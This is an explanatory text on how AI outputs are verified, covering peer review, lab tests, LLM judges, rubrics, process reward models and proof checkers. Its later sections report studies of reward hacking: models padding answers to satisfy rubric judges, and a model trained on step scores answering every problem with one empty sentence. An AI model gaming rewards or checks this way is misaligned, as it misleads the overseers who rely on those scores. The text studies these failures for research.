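A reviewer can often form a first opinion of a paper's novelty and importance from the abstract, a figure and her knowledge of the field. Judging validity usually takes much longer, because it depends on the whole chain of reasoning. Ma argues that prose makes this worse. Authors know which result depends on which assumption, but they write the paper as a continuous story, so every reader who wants to check it has to work out those connections separately.

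Ma proposes that authors also publish a "blueprint", a map that links each claim to its evidence and assumptions. If a map takes ten hours to make and saves each verifier two, five verifiers are enough to recover the time spent. That seems worthwhile for an influential paper, but many papers may never have five people closely check them. A dishonest author could also have an AI model produce a convincing map as easily as a convincing paper, and no map can prove that an experiment took place.

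A plausible paper used to take so much work that few people wrote one carelessly, and Ma describes this effort as a rough filter. Now that AI has made papers easy to write, reviewing every submission can take more time than reviewers have, so they must check less carefully or turn some papers away unread.

AI seems to be both adding to the papers that need review and writing some of the reviews. In October 2025, the computer science section of arXiv, the site where researchers post papers before peer review, stopped accepting survey articles that had not already passed peer review elsewhere. Ma attributes the change to how quickly AI can write papers that contain no new results. At one major AI conference, 21% of the reviews were AI-generated.

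The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had a similar problem with security reports. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, wrote in July 2025 that about 20% of that year's reports were AI "slop" and that only about 5% of all reports had identified a real vulnerability. Three or four people read each report, often for half an hour or more. Even if only three people read each report for half an hour, they spent 30 working hours for every real vulnerability. By these figures, most of the invalid reports were not obvious AI slop, so AI made an existing problem worse. The project stopped paying rewards for reports in January 2026.

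A reviewer with doubts can normally ask the authors. In *Verification Is Not Knowledge*, Hullman (2026) points out that if the authors can't explain their own claims, there is nobody to consult when those claims fail. She suggests that reviewers reserve expert judgment for papers that don't appear to be largely AI-written. This would save reviewers time but would also exclude correct work by people who rely heavily on AI.

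### Laboratory tests

Someone has to make a newly designed protein to find out whether it does what its designer intended, because no one can tell by reading the design. To test whether the protein binds to a target, such as a molecule involved in a disease, a laboratory usually orders DNA that encodes the design, uses cells or cell extracts to produce the protein, and measures whether it attaches to the target.

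In November 2026, OpenAI reported laboratory tests of proteins whose shapes GPT-6.2 had designed. *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (Linford, 2026) reports that 35 of the 322 proteins tested, or about 11%, attached to their targets. At an illustrative $150 per protein, the tests would cost $48,300, or $1,380 per success.

Time is often a bigger obstacle than money. If testing one batch of proteins takes three weeks, ten rounds of designing and testing take 30 weeks, even if the model needs only minutes for each new set of designs. A coding model can get more than ten rounds of results from automatic tests in an afternoon. A laboratory can test many proteins at once, but the model can't learn from the results until they arrive.

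Passing the test also doesn't show that a protein would help a patient, since a protein that attaches to its target may still be harmful or have no effect on the disease. A good design can fail the test, for instance because the cells produced too little of it to measure.

Experiments used to test AI outputs sometimes need checking too. In 2023, the team that ran A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Software proposed the recipes, and robots mixed and heated the powders. Machine-learning models then analyzed X-ray patterns of the products to determine whether each attempt had succeeded.

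Other chemists, among them Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave, reanalysed the patterns and concluded in 2024 that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found the automatic analysis unreliable and argued that many of the supposedly new compounds were probably known ones, in which different elements share the same positions in the crystal. The A-Lab team defended its results but accepted that human experts could analyse the patterns better.

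The dispute was over a program's interpretation of real powders. An experiment produces measurements, which a person or a program must then interpret to reach a verdict. If that interpretation has a high false positive rate, using a faster robot only increases the rate at which wrong results are accepted.

Hullman discusses a harder case, from a thought experiment by the mathematician Terence Tao. An AI system produces a cancer drug that passes a large clinical trial, but no human understands how the system found it. She notes that the system might have exploited a weakness in the trial. For example, if the trial measures tumour size, a drug could pass by shrinking tumours without helping patients live longer. A trial that measures survival would reveal this, but it would take longer.

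### Forecasts that time will check

Some real-world tests take almost no extra work, because someone records the outcome anyway. Weather agencies already track hurricanes with satellites and aircraft, so anyone can check an AI model's three-day forecast by measuring the distance between the storm's predicted position and its actual one. The US National Hurricane Center scores its own forecasts this way, using its final reconstruction of each storm's path.

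Setting up the test takes little more than saving the forecasts, and each check is a short calculation. But a three-day forecast can't be checked for three days, however much anyone spends, and by then people have already decided whether to evacuate. The result still helps forecasters decide how far to trust the model next time. Similarly, if the owner of the online shop relies on complaints to find out whether customers still pay twice, she finds out only after it has happened.

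Storms are also rare. A model may make a hundred forecasts in a season, but if they cover only five storms, many of the errors will be related, because an error in Monday's forecast of a storm will often recur in Tuesday's. Those hundred forecasts are much weaker evidence than forecasts of a hundred different storms. Developers can avoid waiting for new storms by testing the model on past ones, whose paths serve as reference answers, as long as those storms were not in its training data.

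### More hypotheses than anyone can test

Measurements cost money for most scientific questions, and AI seems to be producing ideas faster than laboratories can test them. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.

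Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. Of those who saved time with AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of that time checking AI outputs, and 46% spent more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes.

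These are the scientists' own estimates, and frequent AI users may be overrepresented because the researchers recruited participants through online panels. A longer backlog doesn't mean that experiments have slowed, and many of the ideas in it may not be worth testing. Usage records are consistent with scientists checking selectively. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 scientists. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and more often when the work required greater expertise. The records don't cover checks made outside ChatGPT.

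Robots could shorten the queue for some experiments. But James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that laboratories can so far automate only a few kinds, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive. A cheaper option is to have a model discard the least promising hypotheses before anyone tests them. But it would be hard to find out how often it discarded a correct one, because nobody would test the discarded hypotheses.

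## Language models as judges, with and without rubrics

A language model can assess a tax letter, a research plan or a bug fix within seconds, usually for a few cents. Developers therefore use language models as judges when they have no reference answer or test and expert review would be too slow or expensive.

The judge receives a prompt that contains the task, the output and an instruction such as "decide whether this answer is correct". It usually writes some reasoning and ends with a verdict or a score, which a program reads. A judge can also receive two outputs and pick the better one.

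A language model judge will give a verdict on almost anything, including work it can't assess, and it tends to accept too much. Some judges can even be made to accept an empty response. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. At those rates, if 30% of the answers were correct, only about 52% of the answers the model accepted would be correct.

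### Using the probabilities behind a score

Judges that score outputs from 1 to 5 often give two different outputs the same score, which doesn't help someone who has to choose between them. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports such ties in 26.7% of its comparisons on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

This method uses information that an ordinary judge discards. Just before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible score. Suppose it is scoring two bug fixes. For the first, it gives "5" a probability of 90% and "4" a probability of 10%. For the second, the probabilities are 60% and 40%. An ordinary judge would write 5 both times. The expected scores, which are averages weighted by these probabilities, are 4.9 and 4.6, so the first fix ranks higher.

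Kwok and colleagues also repeat each evaluation and split it into separate criteria. The full formula is

*R* = (1 / *CK*) × Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g *p*(*v_g* | *x*, *c*, *τ*) × *φ*(*v_g*),

where *x* is the task, *τ* is the record of the agent's run and *c* is a criterion. Each *v_g* is a possible score token, *p* is the probability the model gives it and *φ* is its value as a number. The innermost sum is the expected score from one evaluation. The formula then averages it over *K* repeats and *C* criteria.

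To measure the effect of each part, the researchers paired successful and failed runs of the same task and counted how often the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the successful run higher. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 20 score tokens instead of one | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| 16 evaluations instead of one | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| Three criteria instead of any single one | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

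The three criteria were whether the run met every requirement, whether the final output had the expected form, and whether the logs were free of errors. Repeating an evaluation averages out random variation but not mistakes the judge makes every time, so the benefit soon levels off. The gains are modest and were measured on 200 runs and one fairly old model.

One pair of runs shows what happens to ties. Two agents had to speed up a slow database query without changing its result. One waited five minutes for the original query to finish and confirmed that the new one gave the same output. The other compared its query's output with results from an altered copy of the database, and its solution failed the benchmark's hidden test. Kwok and colleagues had the judge evaluate the pair 100 times.

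| Scoring method | Correct run higher | Tie | Wrong run higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written score, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected score, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

If a coin toss settled the ties, the written scores would pick the correct run about 56 times, so the improvement is real but smaller than it looks in the first column. The written scores also never ranked the wrong run higher, so someone who can pass ties on to an expert might prefer written scores.

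The method needs token probabilities, which some companies don't provide for their best models. Kwok and colleagues worked around this by having GPT-5.5 write an analysis of both runs, then having Gemini 2.5 Flash read the analysis and score the runs. This combination was right in 80.1% of comparisons, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own written scores.

### Choosing among twenty attempts

A system that generates 20 attempts at a task can find the best one by comparing every pair, but that takes 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 comparisons. Kwok and colleagues use a shorter tournament:

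1. The program arranges the 20 attempts in a random circle, and the judge compares each with the next one. This takes 20 comparisons. Every attempt appears once in first place and once in second place in the prompt, which offsets the judge's tendency to favour one position.
2. The three attempts with the best results become "pivots".
3. The judge compares each of the other 17 attempts with each pivot (51 comparisons) and the pivots with each other (3 comparisons).

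For *N* attempts and *k* pivots, the total is

*N* + *k*(*N* − *k*) + *k*(*k* − 1)/2,

which is 20 + 51 + 3 = 74 in this case. The true number is often a little lower because the program skips pairs it has already compared in the circle.

Each comparison splits one win between two attempts. The program rescales their scores, *R*₁ and *R*₂, to between 0 and 1, then gives the first attempt 1 / (1 + e^−(*R*₁ − *R*₂)) of the win and the second attempt the rest. With rescaled scores of 0.9 and 0.6, the first gets 0.57 of the win and the second gets 0.43. The program chooses the attempt with the highest average share over all its comparisons.

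In a test with 20 attempts per Terminal-Bench task, a randomly chosen attempt was correct 52.6% of the time. Choosing the attempt with the three-pivot tournament raised this to 66.2%. Comparing every pair raised it to 67.4% but needed almost three times as many comparisons.

The judge helped less when the agent was stronger. GPT-5.5 solved 83.1% of the tasks with one attempt and 86.5% when the judge chose among five. A perfect judge would have raised the score to 92.1%, a gain of 9 points instead of 3.4. On SWE-bench Verified, the judge chose among three attempts, one from each of three models, and reached 78.2%. The best of the three models scored 76.8% alone.

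A judge may do better if it can run code. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to use Python when checking maths solutions. The model checks each solution twice, once from the problem to the answer and once from the answer back to the problem's conditions.

When this judge chose among 128 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, 79.0% of its choices were correct. A 70-billion-parameter reward model, which outputs a score without reasoning, was correct for 55.4% of the problems. But a general reasoning model of the same size and family as the judge reached 72.4% without the special training. Much of the judge's advantage over the reward model therefore seems to come from reasoning before the verdict, and less from the tools and the two-way check.

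### When a judge helps

A judge can be accurate and still be of little use, for example if nearly all the outputs it sees are correct anyway. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, therefore measure "verifier gain":

verifier gain = share of accepted outputs that are correct − share of all outputs that are correct.

If a model solves 60% of problems and 75% of the solutions a judge accepts are correct, generating new solutions until the judge accepts one should raise accuracy by roughly 15 percentage points.

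Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. Using a model as a judge helped least when it judged its own solutions, slightly more when it judged those of another model from the same family, and most when it judged those of a model from a different family. A model accepted another's mistakes more often when their solutions were more alike.

Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. One likely reason is that they already check their work while solving a problem, so a second check by the same model mostly repeats the first. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of the solutions by Qwen3 models but only 1 to 2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

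Judging helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with factual questions. A model that can't answer a factual question correctly usually can't judge whether another answer to it is correct.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that judges miss a much larger share of errors when the model they are judging is strong. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 32% of the wrong maths solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those by Qwen3-32B.

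The researchers suggest an explanation based on individual examples. Weak models often contradict themselves, and the judge can notice the contradictions. A strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so its solution looks sound.

The effect on a judge's usefulness is large. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of correct solutions from both models, and the weaker model is right 50% of the time and the stronger one 80%. Keeping only the accepted solutions raises the share that is correct from 50% to 75% for the weaker model, but only from 80% to 82% for the stronger one.

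Problem difficulty mainly affects how judges grade correct solutions. In the same study, Gupta and Joshi report that judges rejected 49.0% of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On a hard problem, their own answer is more likely to be wrong, so they are more likely to reject a correct solution.

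Paying for a stronger judge helps most on problems of medium difficulty. In *Variation in Verification*, judges' accuracy on these problems rose steadily with their ability to solve them. On hard maths problems, accuracy levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o had little advantage over a 7-billion-parameter model when both judged solutions written by a strong model.

All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and today's judges would detect many of the errors they missed. But today's models also produce errors that are harder to find, so a developer who measured a judge's accuracy on last year's model should measure it again before using the judge on a new one.

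### Why nine judges are worth about two

One remedy for an unreliable judge is to have several judges vote. As with human graders, this works well only if the judges make mistakes independently. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested whether language models do.

Nine models from seven families judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority label as correct.

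The number of independent votes that a panel is worth depends on how strongly the judges' errors are correlated:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*),

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always fail on the same items. Kohli measured 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. At that correlation, no number of additional judges could bring the total above about 2.6.

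The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member alone was right on 71.8%. If the judges had had the same individual error rates but made their errors independently, the panel would have been right on about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since people also disagreed about many of the pairs. But the result was similar on a benchmark of paired answers in which one is clearly better. There the nine judges were worth 1.99 votes, and the panel was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for its best member. However, a developer needs known answers to find out which judge is best.

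Kohli's results also complicate the advice to use a different model family. Judges from different families had errors almost as strongly correlated as judges from the same family (0.389 compared with about 0.436). The pair with the most strongly correlated errors was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Letting the judges reason before they answered made the correlation stronger.

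Lu and colleagues found that a model is less likely to accept another model's mistakes when the two solve problems differently. Kohli compared judges with each other and found that they tend to fail on the same items. These findings are compatible, and together they favour one good judge, unlike the model it evaluates, over a large panel.

### What judges cost

Setting up a language model as a judge can require only a prompt. If someone will rely on its verdicts, the setup should also include a sample of outputs labeled by experts, because otherwise nobody knows the judge's error rates.

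A single judgment costs cents or less, but the methods that make judges more accurate multiply the number of calls. In their main experiments, Kwok and colleagues judged each comparison on three criteria, eight times each, for a total of 24 evaluations. A tournament that chooses the best of 20 attempts through 74 comparisons would take 1,776 evaluations and cost about $18, at an illustrative one cent per evaluation. Comparing every pair would cost about $46.

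The delay is short, since each judgment takes seconds and many can run at the same time. The main drawback is usually wrong verdicts, because judges often accept faulty work. If a model in training learns to repeat a fault that the judge accepts, the whole run can collapse.

### Turning an expert's judgment into a rubric

A general instruction such as "decide whether this answer is correct" leaves the judge to work out which criteria matter. An expert can list and weight the criteria in advance in a rubric, so that the judge only has to decide whether the output meets each one.

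Anna, the client who wants to sell her condo, needs to know more than whether both sale dates qualify for the tax break. A simple rubric for her question might look like this, with invented weights:

| Criterion | Weight | Met by an answer that omits the deadline? |
|---|---|---|
| Says that both dates qualify for the tax break | 4 | Yes |
| Warns that she will lose it around the end of August 2027 | 4 | No |
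| Says that it covers up to $250,000 of gains | 2 | Yes |

The usual score is the total weight of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the total of the positive weights. This answer gets (4 + 2) / 10 = 0.6. A rubric can also contain penalties, which are criteria with negative weights. If this rubric subtracted 3 points for inventing a tax rule, an answer that met all three positive criteria but invented a tax rule would score (10 − 3) / 10 = 0.7.

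*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that checking an answer against a reference is the simplest case of a rubric, with one criterion and a weight of 1. More criteria allow partial credit, but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) warns that when scores are averaged, a model can recover the reward it loses on a critical criterion by meeting easier ones.

One remedy is to group criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If the first two criteria in Anna's rubric form a group worth 8 points, the score for the answer without the deadline drops from 0.6 to 0.2.

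A rubric can save money because the expert's work is a one-time cost. Suppose a tax adviser who earns $100 an hour spends an hour writing a rubric for one training task. If a model goes through the training tasks five times and makes eight attempts at each task per pass, the judge uses the rubric 40 times, and the adviser's work costs $2.50 per check. If she read all 40 answers herself, at 15 minutes each, she would need ten hours, or $25 per check. The judge can also give a verdict in seconds, even when the adviser is unavailable.

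### HealthBench and training on rubric scores

The best-known example in medicine is HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians with experience across 60 countries helped develop it. They wrote separate criteria for each conversation, covering areas such as factual accuracy, safety and communication. A language model can then apply these criteria to any number of new answers.

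An average score on such a benchmark can hide dangerous failures. The same survey reports that leading models doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year, but that their worst-case performance was about a third lower than the average. The models remained unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information.

Rubric scores can also serve as rewards in training, much as test results do in RLVR. The quality of the rubric affects how well the trained model performs. Gupta and Joshi report that a model trained with rubrics scored 35.9 on HealthBench when the rubrics' author had reference answers, and 32.0 when the author did not. In another experiment they describe, reversing the meaning of the criteria reduced a model's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving out some criteria reduced it much less. The model was therefore learning from the content of the criteria, not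 just from extra practice.

Rubrics can be useful even for problems with known answers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that uses rubrics to penalise faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. It also reports that combining answer checking with rubric scores gave better results than either alone.

### When the judge misreads a criterion

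A rubric score can be wrong because the judge misreads a criterion or because the rubric omits one. Suppose the answer tells Anna "not to wait too long", and the judge counts this as the warning about August 2027. The score rises from 0.6 to 1.0, although the answer still doesn't mention the deadline. If the tax adviser instead forgot to include the deadline in the rubric, the answer scores 1.0 by meeting the two remaining criteria, without any mistake by the judge.

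A better judge can fix only the first error. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two errors by training the same small model on medical questions with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), which costs much more to run. Three leading models served as a reference panel.

On answers from before training, the weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria and the strong judge 4.8%, measured against the panel's majority.

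Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took a new set of answers and looked at the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit. They then calculated what share of these criteria, by weight, all three panel members rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% under the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% under the strong judge.

These percentages cover only the rubric's newly credited criteria. They are much higher than the judge's average error rate because they measure only the changes that training rewarded. So a judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to how much of a model's apparent progress is real.

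The misread criteria fell into three groups of similar size:

- The answer met only part of a criterion with several parts (36.0%). For example, it mentioned a drug but not the dose.
- The judge credited something that the answer only implied or didn't support (34.6%).
- The answer covered the right topic or a related idea, but did not make the required claim (29.4%).

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were almost the same. This suggests that rubric authors could prevent some of the mistakes whichever judge they use, for instance by splitting a two-part criterion in two.

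Scores on HealthBench, which the training didn't use, followed the same pattern. With the weak judge, the model peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain. With the strong judge, it reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended.

### When the rubric leaves something out

By those measures, using the strong judge had largely solved the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues then asked the three panel models to compare answers from before and after training under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it.

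The panel also rated both sets of answers on a seven-point scale without using the rubric. Training had improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered the other ratings:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The rubrics probably caused this, because about 90% of their weight was for things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain format. Only 8.6% was for avoiding faults or getting facts right. The trained model met 42.5% of the criteria for what to include, up from 27.6%, but slightly fewer of the criteria for accuracy and avoiding faults than before. Its answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

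A rubric's author can list what a good answer to a medical question should mention, but not every way an answer might mislead, so adding material reliably raises the score. Mahmoud and colleagues show that these changes occurred together, but did not test whether different weights would have prevented the decline.

The rubrics in this study came from a collection that a program generated from reference answers, so a physician might have written better ones. But HealthBench has the same imbalance, with about 76% of its weight on things an answer should contain. Because the benchmark shares this weakness with the training rubrics, the rise in the HealthBench score under the strong judge is weaker evidence of better answers than it seems.

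The evidence against the trained model also has limits. The judgments without a rubric came from language models, which may share a bias, and no physician compared the answers. Each setting had only one training run. Still, the judgments from all three models on the panel agreed on the direction of the changes, and the same pattern appeared on science questions. Overall quality declined less than half as much under the strong judge as under the weak one.

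Researchers have begun to look for remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of the rubric at every training step, so the model can't rely on the same few criteria. This makes a rubric harder to exploit but can't add a criterion its author forgot. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to find and repair defects in the rubric before training starts.

Developers can also have experts compare a sample of answers from before and after training without showing them the rubric. At an illustrative $60 per pair, 100 comparisons would cost $6,000. If physicians preferred the untrained model on 78% of questions, as the panel did, 100 comparisons would almost certainly reveal that preference.

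## Checking the reasoning and not only the answer

A model can reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. Suppose it has to solve 5 − (3 − *x*) = 9 and writes this:

1. Remove the brackets: 5 − 3 − *x* = 9.
2. Simplify: 2 − *x* = 9.
3. So *x* = 9 − 2 = 7.

The first step is wrong, because the minus sign in front of the brackets should turn −*x* into +*x*. The third is wrong too, because 2 − *x* = 9 gives *x* = −7. The two mistakes cancel out, so the final answer of 7 is correct, and a program that compares it with the reference answer accepts the solution. In RLVR the attempt gets the full reward, so training makes both mistakes more likely, and the model will fail on the next problem where it makes only one of them.

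An outcome check covers only the final result. A step check evaluates each step of the reasoning, so it can reject a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning and show where the first error occurs. Proofs need step checks even more, because the problem already states the conclusion and only the argument needs checking. The proof assistant Lean checks every step of a formal proof, but language models do most of their reasoning in ordinary prose, which Lean can't check.

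### Where step labels come from

A process reward model is trained to score individual reasoning steps. To train one, developers need many steps labeled as good or bad.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) introduced PRM800K, the first large collection of step labels. People marked each step of a model's maths solutions as positive, negative or neutral, up to and including the first mistake. The dataset has about 800,000 labels for 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The team mostly chose solutions that its current reward model rated highly but that had a wrong answer, since each was certain to contain a mistake the model had missed.

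The trained model estimated the probability that each step was correct, and a solution's score was the product of these probabilities. This penalises long solutions (twenty steps at 97% each give a score of only 54%), so some later models use the lowest step probability instead.

Lightman and colleagues then used the model to choose the best of 100 solutions to each of 234 recent exam questions. Its choices were correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. The comparison is uneven because the two reward models learned from different solutions. But in a smaller experiment where both kinds of model learned from the same solutions, step labels also gave better results, although a large process reward model supplied the labels instead of people.

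Labelling 800,000 steps by hand would take about 6,700 hours and cost $200,000, or $2.67 per solution, assuming 30 seconds per step and $30 an hour. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the hand-assigned labels in PRM800K are wrong.

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the people with further attempts by a model. A program cuts the solution off after a step, has a model finish it several times from there, and compares each final answer with the reference. The label for step *t* is

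*c_t* = continuations from step *t* that end correctly / all continuations from step *t*.

Labelling a 10-step solution with 8 continuations per step takes 80 continuations. If each has 1,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $1, labelling the solution costs 8 cents.

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) lowers the number of completions by searching only for the first mistake. The program starts in the middle of the solution. If any continuation from there ends correctly, it assumes the first half is sound and searches the second half. If none does, it searches the first half. A ten-step solution then takes at most four rounds, or 32 completions.

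These labels measure how often one particular model still reaches the reference answer from a step, whereas a person judges whether the step is correct and sensible. In the example with the brackets, a model that usually makes the second sign error would reach 7 from the faulty first step, so that step would get a high label. A correct first step in a very hard problem gets a zero if the model can't finish the problem. Chance adds more errors. If the model succeeds from a step 20% of the time, it still has a 17% chance of failing eight times in a row. The method also can't label proofs, which have no final answer to compare.

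Developers can also have a stronger model label the steps. *PRO-Step* (2026) did this for agents that search for information and compared the labels with those of a leading model. Agreement, measured by Cohen's κ, was 0.82 for steps that give an answer and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for reasoning steps, barely better than chance. Reasoning steps made up only 10% of the steps compared, but they are where a step check can add the most.

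*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) labels reasoning steps without a judge. A program builds chains of logical steps, puts errors into some of them, and translates the chains into ordinary language. Because the program places the errors, the label for every step is exact, but these errors may not resemble the ones that models make.

### What happens when step scores become the reward

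A trained process reward model can score every step of a solution in one pass, so it is fast and takes little compute to use. This makes it attractive as a reward in training, but recent experiments suggest that it works poorly in that role when nothing else checks the answer.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on competition problems with a process reward model's score as the only reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while the share of correct answers stayed below 4%.

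To find out what the model had learned, they rephrased its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics.

| Solutions scored | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training had raised the reward model's score by 0.395, and rephrasing the solutions removed 0.169 of that gain, or 43%. That part of the gain came from style. Rephrasing ordinary solutions had lowered the score from a larger version of the same reward model by only 0.02 on average, so rewording does not normally cause a drop this large. The other 57% of the gain remained, but so few answers were correct that it is hardly evidence of better reasoning.

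Training with a second process reward model raised the reward to its maximum within 100 steps, but accuracy fell to zero. The model being trained had learned to answer every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. That answer scored well because the reward model checks for wrong steps and uses the lowest score, and a sentence without mathematics contains no wrong step. The same reward model had resisted a direct attack in which Tiwari and colleagues searched for strings that would raise its score.

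*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) compared rewarding correct final answers with rewarding the product of the step scores, in separate training runs. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 71.11% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, with the final-answer reward and 31.16% with the step reward. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the scores were nearly equal (92.33% and 92.00%), so rewarding step scores does not always lower accuracy substantially.

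The paper's own method uses step scores only when every attempt at a problem fails and outcome rewards therefore give no signal. The untrained small model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems in one training set. The program credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps, then compares this total with the average for the same problem. A trick that raises all the totals equally therefore gives no advantage.

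With this method, the small model scored 72.10% on GSM8K, about the same as with outcome rewards alone. On harder competition problems, it improved from 15.10% to 27.71%. Step scores seem more useful for ranking failed attempts than for replacing an answer check that works.

### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to check proofs

A proof can't be verified by checking a final answer. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to find faults, without a reference solution, in proofs written in ordinary language. DeepSeek released the model in November 2025.

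A model wrote proofs for 17,503 competition problems that require them, and mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0.

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds and gives a score *s′*. If the expert's score is *s*, its reward is

1 − |*s′* − *s*|,

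provided that the response has the required format. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof the expert scored 0 earns half the reward.

This reward has a gap like the one in the brackets example. A verifier can correctly give a bad proof a score of 0 but justify it with a fault that doesn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore added "meta-verification", a check of the verifier's analysis. Experts graded a set of analyses by whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. The team trained a second model to predict those grades and multiplied the verifier's reward by the predicted grade.

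The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. Expert grades would have been better evidence of quality, because the second model produced these quality ratings and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it.

The team then trained a model to write proofs, with the verifier's score as the main reward. This model also had to assess its own proof. Its reward was

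0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score × quality of its own analysis).

A correct proof scores 1 if the model also assesses it accurately. A worthless proof scores 0.24 if the model rates it as worthless and explains why, and 0 if the model rates it as perfect. Before this training, the model tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws.

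Learning to solve problems does not reliably teach a model to check solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models only to solve maths problems, then had them judge another model's solutions. Judging accuracy barely changed for the smallest model, fell from 59.8% to 55.2% for the middle one and rose from 64.5% to 68.8% for the largest. Training the models only to judge their own solutions made all three better judges, and they solved problems about as well as the versions trained to solve them.

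As DeepSeek's proofs improved, their faults became harder for people to find, and labelling them took longer. The team automated it:

1. The verifier analyses each proof many times.
2. For every analysis that reports a fault, several further checks decide by majority whether the fault is real.
3. If enough confirmed analyses give the proof its lowest score, that score becomes the label.
4. If no reported fault is confirmed, the proof gets a 1. The team discards unclear cases or sends them to experts.

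This procedure replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues write that its labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they give no figure.

For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times, or 4,096 analyses in the first round. It then paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight analyses, preferably ones that reported faults, and wrote an improved proof for each pair. This produced 512 new proofs per round, for up to 16 rounds. If every new proof also gets 64 analyses, a problem that uses all the rounds needs roughly half a million analyses. At an illustrative one cent per analysis, checking costs $41 in the first round and about $5,000 over all the rounds. The analyses within a round can run at the same time, so the delay comes mainly from the number of rounds.

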